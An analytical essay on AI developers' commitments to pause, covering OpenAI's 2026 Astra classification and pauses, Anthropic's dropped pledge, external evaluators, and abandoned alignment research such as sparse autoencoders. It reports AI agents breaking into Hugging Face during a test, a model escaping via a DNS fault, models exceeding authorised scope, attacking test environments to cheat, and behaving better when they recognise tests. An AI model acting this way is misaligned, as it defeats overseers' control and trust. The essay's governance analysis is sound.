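After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

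Reportedly, none of the twelve companies scored above 50 per cent on a clear commitment to halt. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most of them could have promised much more using practices that already existed.

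These scores are weak evidence about whether developers would stop. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and the researchers graded only what the companies had written. A company could stop promptly despite having a vague framework, or it could rewrite a precise one, as Anthropic, which had the best score, did about two months later.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

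Anthropic's old condition for pausing had been in writing for more than two years. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company was close to meeting it, because Anthropic ran most of the relevant tests and decided what to change. Pfizer and BioNTech changed their vaccine trial's schedule without seeing separate results for the vaccine and placebo groups. Anthropic's managers, by contrast, knew a lot about what their next models could do, and they did not need a regulator's agreement to change the condition.

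There is a respectable argument for the change. A company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, and a promise that its managers would break under pressure gives false comfort. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar exception. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce that it is doing so, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

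Anthropic's exception is much wider, since a competitor only has to be close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On that estimate, few developers would have a lead large enough to trigger a pause. If they all adopted the same exception, no developer would be committed to pausing in a close race, when developers are most likely to cut corners.

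This case shows how a developer can avoid a pause by changing the rule before anyone can establish that its condition has been met. It leaves open whether Anthropic would have obeyed the old rule.

### What OpenAI promised to do at the Critical level

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best test so far of a written promise to halt. Its framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

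A model qualifies as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at that point until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

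OpenAI could end the halt by deciding what the safeguards should be, because the condition requires only that they be "specified." Elsewhere, however, the company committed to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. It described detailed controls for High models but not for Critical ones, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

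OpenAI's 2023 version was stricter on this point. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the company could continue developing only models that scored High or below after mitigation, so the framework made no provision for continuing with a model that still scored Critical. The two versions are hard to compare exactly because in 2025 OpenAI stopped rerunning ability tests on models with their safeguards in place, a method it called flawed.

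### How Astra reached it

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

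On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, was Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made clear that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a formal classification. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this slowdown as required by the framework.

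Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many Astra jobs, but other Astra jobs met the new requirements and continued. The company also announced that it would change the framework.

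OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later.

| Under the 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold | Tightened security and monitoring before it formally classified Astra |
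| Halt development of a Critical model until a Critical standard has been specified | Paused some Astra work, continued the rest under stricter controls, and classified the model as Critical once it judged the safeguards ready |
| Use safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, both in development and at release | Judged its own safeguards sufficient for release |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, then classified Astra under the existing framework on 1 September |

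### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

OpenAI probably followed the rule as written. The halt applied to a model that had reached the Critical level, and by the time the company made that finding, it had safeguards it considered adequate. But if a halt begins only with a formal finding, and the developer chooses when to make it, the developer can finish the safeguards first. OpenAI continued some of the model's training during the 25 days when it thought the model might be Critical.

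The Women's Health Initiative avoided this problem by scheduling its interim analyses in advance. An AI developer could similarly set a deadline for the classification, or treat a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule that out.

It is also unclear how much of the stop was due to the capability threshold. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had not promised to pause after such an event. The possible Critical finding led to tighter security for Astra and monitoring whenever the model used tools. The finding may also have kept some jobs paused for longer, but OpenAI would have made some of these changes anyway.

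To its credit, OpenAI did not exploit the vagueness of its own definition by arguing that its evidence did not amount to "many" critical systems. That evidence included a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws, two previously unknown flaws that Astra discovered during a newer test, and working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. However, the classification had some commercial value, since customers could see from it how capable the new model was.

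OpenAI's own staff saw the results as they arrived. Under the company's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A drug company usually chooses its data monitoring committee too, but the committee sees the interim results before the company does.

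OpenAI reported that stopping caused great expense and delayed its research, and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Researchers could not resume a job until it met the new requirements, however long that took, the company's vice-president for research and safety said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But the delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI still had a model to sell afterwards. The episode is fairly good evidence that a developer will accept a short delay, but little evidence of whether OpenAI would give up a model, or wait a year, if it could not make the safeguards work.

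Outsiders also could not easily judge the safeguards. In a set of attempts to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. But if Astra had made no attempts in 100 such tests, its true rate could still be about 3 per cent by the rule of three, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

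OpenAI therefore added more safeguards, including classifiers that can stop unauthorised actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking.

### A stop in September and a shelved model

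OpenAI's broadest known pause began on 20 September and was not triggered by a capability threshold. A research model in training had exploited a fault in DNS settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarizes the company's own account.

News that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra came eight days after the escape. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

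This is the clearest example of a developer acting on a bad alignment result, but the criterion existed only in outline. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed behaviour that would count against a model, such as trying to escape a container or lying to please a user, and required enough protection against a misaligned model. It did not specify how often a model could exceed its authority before the company would hold it back, so someone had to decide what rate was too high after seeing the results. OpenAI's own researchers saw those results, and the framework gave the company's leadership the final say.

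OpenAI gave up a product that it had expected to launch within weeks, while its rivals were releasing new models every month, which makes the decision a better test than the August delay. However, GPT-6 Astra remained available, so the company lost an upgrade but kept its main product. After the Hugging Face break-in and the escape of 20 September, a third incident could also have been very expensive. These reasons do not make the decision any less real, and a drug company that stops a harmful trial has similar ones.

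The test results were evidence about OpenAI's methods as well as about one model. On 1 September OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, citing its tendency to stay within its authorised scope. By the end of the month the company was holding back the next version over the same kind of behaviour. The problem might have been a training mistake that engineers could soon correct, or an early sign that the methods were becoming less reliable as the models became more capable. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra did not depend on which explanation was correct, and OpenAI had no failure criterion under which to record the result.

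### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a system of gates. The system divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees, and release to outsiders, and it requires a safety review before a model can enter the next stage.

This puts the burden on the people who want to proceed, as at DARPA and unlike in a Nunn-McCurdy review. OpenAI assesses the safeguards as well as the model, and what it expects of them changes at each stage. During research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Alignment matters more once employees give the model access to real files and systems.

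How well a gate works depends on the criteria for passing it. OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that in September OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI also recommended setting thresholds that would block a model if it too often recognised that it was being tested. A reviewer has more discretion with a safety case than with a numerical threshold, and will probably find it harder to reject a case that colleagues have spent months preparing.

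OpenAI's staff produce the evidence for these reviews. The company said that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its board. It acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases, and named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. But it made that decision seven weeks before publishing this account, so it is unclear whether the reviews have yet stopped a model its managers wanted to release.

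A gate between research and internal use also comes too late for some of the worst accidents. The July break-in happened during an evaluation and the September escape during training, before either model would have needed permission for internal use. OpenAI has a more immediate rule for these cases. Under the monitoring system it described in August, its safety, security and research teams receive the most serious alerts and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company has since built a central control that can stop further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家.

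The 30-minute rule is probably the best-drafted tripwire OpenAI has described. It specifies who must act, how soon, and what they should do if they remain unsure. Like France's rule after the Rennes trial, it accepts false alarms because a pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Halting a whole line of models is disruptive and hard to reverse, and OpenAI's rules for doing so are much less definite.

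### Judges from outside

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release until the company meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Under the 2025 framework, the board can reverse a decision by management. Formally, this is more power than a data monitoring committee has. But although the board's committee can demand reports, it depends largely on what managers tell it, and managers have formed their own view of the evidence by the time they report.

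In September Amodei proposed that developers give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

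Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training has rewarded models for working against the company, whether hard tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried to do so during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behavior. OpenAI claims the answers are reassuring, but any of these claims could prove false, so Apollo's findings should be more informative than a general statement that the models seem well aligned.

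Apollo cannot stop a training run, but it can publish its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These are fairly good terms for a critic working inside a company. They put OpenAI under some of the pressure that drug companies face from the FDA's access to committee records, but OpenAI, unlike a drug company, does not need a regulator's approval for its next product.

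Anthropic has invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding is inconvenient for a developer that says it wants to slow down, so its publication suggests that an invited evaluator can be candid.

External auditors may come next. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September that provides for an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. According to thezvi, OpenAI presented its agreements with the four evaluators as a way to meet its commitments under the accord.

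### What the law adds

California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Even the maximum fine is tiny for these companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

The law may also discourage clear promises. A developer that promises to halt at a threshold risks a fine if it continues, but it risks very little if it says only that it may consider a pause. OpenAI covers its legal duties in California and the European Union in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework included internal practices that went beyond what the law required. The promise to halt at the Critical level is in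 the Preparedness Framework, so it isn't clear that a regulator could punish OpenAI for breaking it.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must by law manage serious risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict the sale of a general-purpose model or order its recall. This power is the closest equivalent in these laws to the FDA's clinical hold. But it applies to models on the market, so it would do little about a model that escapes during training.

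### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic chose to delay even though in February it had dropped its written pledge to pause. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but it gave no public criteria for sufficient progress.

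The company's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, although investors may have had unrelated reasons to buy them. Anthropic's investors still expected to get the product, unlike Pfizer's investors after Pfizer dropped torcetrapib.

Amodei also called for legislation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The law would require developers to assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally, and would let authorities block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also stop the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors.

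Anthropic has adopted a voluntary waiting period of 14 days. The difference between this and the wait it would accept under a rule for all developers roughly indicates how much more caution a company will accept if its competitors have to accept it too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said voluntary action would not be enough. Critics of his earlier essay had worried that tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards.

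A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal of their own. They wanted the industry to limit how far AI could surpass human abilities, and to raise the limit as safeguards and people's abilities improved. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the company accepted that interpreting these standards would always require some judgement.

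OpenAI proposed to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then for N pieces

perplexity = exp(−[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] / N)

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower figures are better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it is hard to improve without making the model better at prediction. But developers divide text into pieces differently, which changes the figure. If two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, one that divides it into 100 pieces might have a perplexity of 10, while one that divides it into 125 would then have a perplexity of about 6.3. Measuring by character would solve this problem, but developers would still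 need to agree on test passages that none of their models had seen in training.

Perplexity would also be a surrogate endpoint, since what matters is what the model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore stay on the permitted side of a perplexity threshold while its models became much more dangerous. OpenAI wanted to use other tests alongside perplexity, which would help. The company had published its models' perplexity over time, but it had calculated the figures with internal code and outsiders could not verify them.

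The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which OpenAI has found harder as models become more capable. This is the most promising part of the proposal as a failure criterion. If monitoring stops working above a certain level of capability and nobody can fix it, the companies would have agreed in advance not to go further by that route. They would still have to decide what error rate counts as reliable and how long to keep trying to fix it.

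OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. It had been more specific three years earlier, when its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to limit the yearly growth in AI capability, and that an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, should inspect the most powerful systems. In another recent statement, OpenAI said it would argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

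Both companies also said they would stop altogether if they reached certain conclusions. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Neither company said what evidence would lead it to stop.

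## Alignment research programmes that were dropped

Researchers have given up on several alignment methods, and some have published their reasons. Some dropped a single tool, such as a technique for reading a model's internal workings, while others dropped a whole research programme, which may use many tools. A researcher can do either and still believe that people will be able to align advanced AI.

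### MIRI's project of 2017

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, began looking for a practical way to build AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method by which today's models learn. In gradient descent, a computer makes many small adjustments to billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors, and nobody designs the reasoning that results.

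MIRI kept most of this work private. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon human-level AI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed, though no experiment had refuted the idea. This is a judgement of futility, and like conditional power it depends on assumptions about the future. Suppose a project needs six results and has produced one in three years. At that rate it needs another 15 years. A researcher would stop if they expected human-level AI in ten years, but carry on if they expected it in 30.

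Soares also didn't know whether MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself was to blame. A trial stopped for futility leaves a similar doubt about the drug. Some MIRI staff kept trying to rescue the project, while others left or moved to different research.

MIRI mentioned no kill criterion set beforehand and no outside reviewer. The people who ended the project had been the most enthusiastic about it, which is unusual given the research on escalation of commitment. It probably helped that MIRI was running several other lines of research and had received more than $6 million in donations that year, which put it in a much better position to drop a project than a company with only one drug. Because the work was private, outsiders cannot check whether Soares gave up too early or too late.

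### Sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had test results to go on when it turned away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so people cannot read the list directly. An SAE rewrites it using a much larger dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept, such as baseball. Training minimises

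‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x is the original list, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged its progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they used to do so. Both measures are surrogate endpoints, and an SAE can do well on them without finding the concepts that the model uses.

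The team then tested SAEs more directly by using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. It reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already help with some useful task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

The team tested the SAE against a linear probe, a simple detector that multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The SAE version did the same with a handful of SAE features in place of the activations. The team expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

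The researchers trained the detectors on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 model for 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different collections. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into helping) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

Each score in this table is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

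| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss when the probe used the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss after further training of the SAE on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A detector that used a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 features handled familiar kinds of prompt well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap.

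The table shows one reason. Even a linear probe did worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the SAE must have discarded some relevant information. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 with the original activations.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a misleading clue in the training data. A feature for question marks separated the two sets of examples very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed clues of this kind from the data, which also stopped the linear probe from learning them.

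### From a bad result to a decision

Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". Other researchers were also getting negative results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs at tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs did worse than simple alternatives at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, such as making it write about baseball. SAEs had also disappointed people who used them to remove knowledge from a model or to detect deception.

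Several weak results can add up to stronger evidence. Four failures, each one and a half times as likely if SAEs are a poor tool as if they are a good one, would together multiply the odds that SAEs are a poor tool by about five. This calculation treats the failures as independent, which they were not entirely, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team were also among Kantamneni's co-authors.

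The team gave SAE research a lower priority. It said it had thought an SAE should beat the linear probe, or at least come close while working differently. This was nearly a kill criterion, but the team had not set a numerical threshold or promised to stop if the SAE fell short. The researchers who made the decision had built many of the SAEs, and they disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent result deserved. They kept using SAEs to explore models and said they might return to the research if somebody made significant progress on their main defects.

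### Whether the test was fair

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that DeepMind's test could not show much about SAEs. He expected that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a detector using a few of those concepts might still do no better than a linear probe. In his view, DeepMind had instead tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.

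If he is right, the test could barely distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. Smith and colleagues partly conceded this, writing that they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should win. In the exchange with Marks, a member of the team replied that a close second place would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggested that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. This defence is reasonable, since a safety tool ought to be able to find harmful intent.

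Marks thought it would be fairer if someone who understands the features chose which ones a detector may use. He also argued that when an obvious method that uses no interpretability beats an SAE, people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole. On that view, DeepMind's results count more against interpretability research than against SAEs.

Some researchers continued to work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The blogger agarriga called the turn against SAEs an overcorrection in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. Kantamneni and his co-authors also thought further work was reasonable for anyone with a promising direction, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they distinguished this from believing that current SAEs work well.

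The best later result for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes from using them to steer a model's text towards a chosen concept. Wu and colleagues' AxBench test uses another model to score each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The total is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that Wu and colleagues had not tested SAEs fairly. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute, but still did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt.

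Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal, which seems about right. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels and dropped features that looked poor at steering, so the result does not apply to a typical feature. Their method also needs labelled data, but much of the appeal of SAEs was that they could find concepts nobody had thought to label.

Other evidence from 2026 is less favourable to SAEs. The training method in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) substantially improved SAE detectors on unfamiliar data, but probes on the raw activations still did better. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9 per cent of the known features in artificial data, even though those designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Variation explained therefore failed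 badly as a surrogate for feature recovery, which makes DeepMind's decision look better than the harmful-intent test alone did.

### A two-week limit

Late in 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced that it had also given up its larger aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team admits to "significant tactical errors" in its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mainly failing to measure progress on useful tasks. It now chooses a practical safety goal, finds a task on current models that can stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

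*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model had apparently stopped misbehaving in alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition by adjusting the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They derived the adjustment from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this method.

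The team's new approach includes a rule for ending small exploratory projects. Researchers set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task on which their findings make a measurable difference. If they cannot find one, they should move on after at most one extension. The team also recommends discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

A two-week limit will probably end work on some ideas that needed two years. Google DeepMind accepts this risk and wants part of the field to keep doing slower, curiosity-driven work. It set no similar time limit for the pragmatic approach as a whole.

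### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI ended a much larger programme, though no test result counted against it. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would have four years to try to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

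OpenAI's goal had a deadline, which Anthropic's account of its pessimistic scenario lacks. OpenAI also outlined a test in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. This would have been a good failure criterion if OpenAI had specified a detection rate and what it would do if the techniques fell short by 2027.

The programme lasted about ten of its planned 48 months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised 20 per cent share. OpenAI could spread that share over four years, but it dissolved the team within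 the first.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had found nothing to show that its approach couldn't work. In December 2023 it reported a mildly encouraging experiment in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4 on language tasks, and GPT-4 then performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. The end of the programme is not evidence about whether the method works, just as the early closure of the CONVINCE trial was not evidence about the blood-pressure drugs it tested.

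### ARIA's cancelled grant

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme because it expected the work to become unnecessary. The programme aims to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA had paid several teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals for the machine-learning work. It then planned to give one organisation £18 million to do it, with applications due by 1 October 2025, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025).

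In November ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the selection. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, had seen the last four or five leading models improve so quickly that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without the grant. He told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose nobody. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could withdraw so late.

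ARIA had no published kill criterion for this, but the grant served as a gate because no second-phase money would be released until a team was approved. As with ARPA-E's terminations, ARIA could spend the money on other parts of the programme. It put more effort into mathematical tools and shifted the practical applications towards cybersecurity. Nora Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in 2026.

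ARIA says the programme's core mission is unchanged, so it did not abandon the approach or the belief behind it. The decision rests on ARIA's forecast of what commercial models will be able to do. If they lack some of the expected capabilities, the programme will have to find another way to get them.

### Losing hope in alignment itself

Most of these researchers kept working on AI safety. According to the introduction to Wiblin's interview with him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead, but his team still expects a partial understanding of models to be useful. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, to work on much the same problem.

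In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it had become more pessimistic and thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI also wrote that it should "just ditch" old beliefs or strategies that turned out to be wrong and move on.

The failure of the 2017 project is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. It was one group's attempt at an unusual approach, and the group could not tell whether the theory or the execution was at fault. MIRI also had other reasons for pessimism. In 2020 it already doubted most alignment proposals it had seen, largely on theoretical grounds, and AI then advanced quickly. Someone who agreed with Soares about the project but rejected those theoretical arguments would have had little reason to give up on alignment.

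## Whether a trial-style rule could show that an alignment approach has failed

None of the groups that dropped an alignment method had set a threshold in advance that would require them to stop. A rule like those used in clinical trials would include one. Such a rule is easy to write and works well in theory. Most of the difficulties come from limits on what an AI developer can measure.

### An invented rule

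In a hypothetical case, the backers of an alignment approach claim that models trained with it misbehave severely in at most 1 of every 1,000 test cases. Severe misbehaviour might mean deleting a user's files to hide a mistake, or trying to switch off a monitor. A developer plans to train five successive models with the approach and test each on 3,000 fresh cases. The developer agrees in advance that the approach will have failed if any one model misbehaves severely in nine or more cases.

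At the claimed rate, a model will fail three cases on average. For rare events like these, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any particular number. If the average is m, the chance of exactly k failures is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 3, the chances for nine and above add up to 0.38 per cent, which is the false-alarm rate for one model. Over five models it is

1 − (1 − 0.0038)⁵ = 1.9 per cent

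This calculation is simpler than the one for interim analyses because each model gets new cases, whereas successive analyses of a trial include some of the same patients. Nine is also the lowest limit that keeps the total below the customary 5 per cent; a limit of eight would raise it to 5.8 per cent.

| True rate of severe misbehaviour | Average failures in 3,000 cases | Nine or more on the first model | Nine or more on at least one of five |
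|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (as claimed) | 3 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 6 | 15% | 56% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 9 | 54% | 98% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 15 | 96% | Almost 100% |

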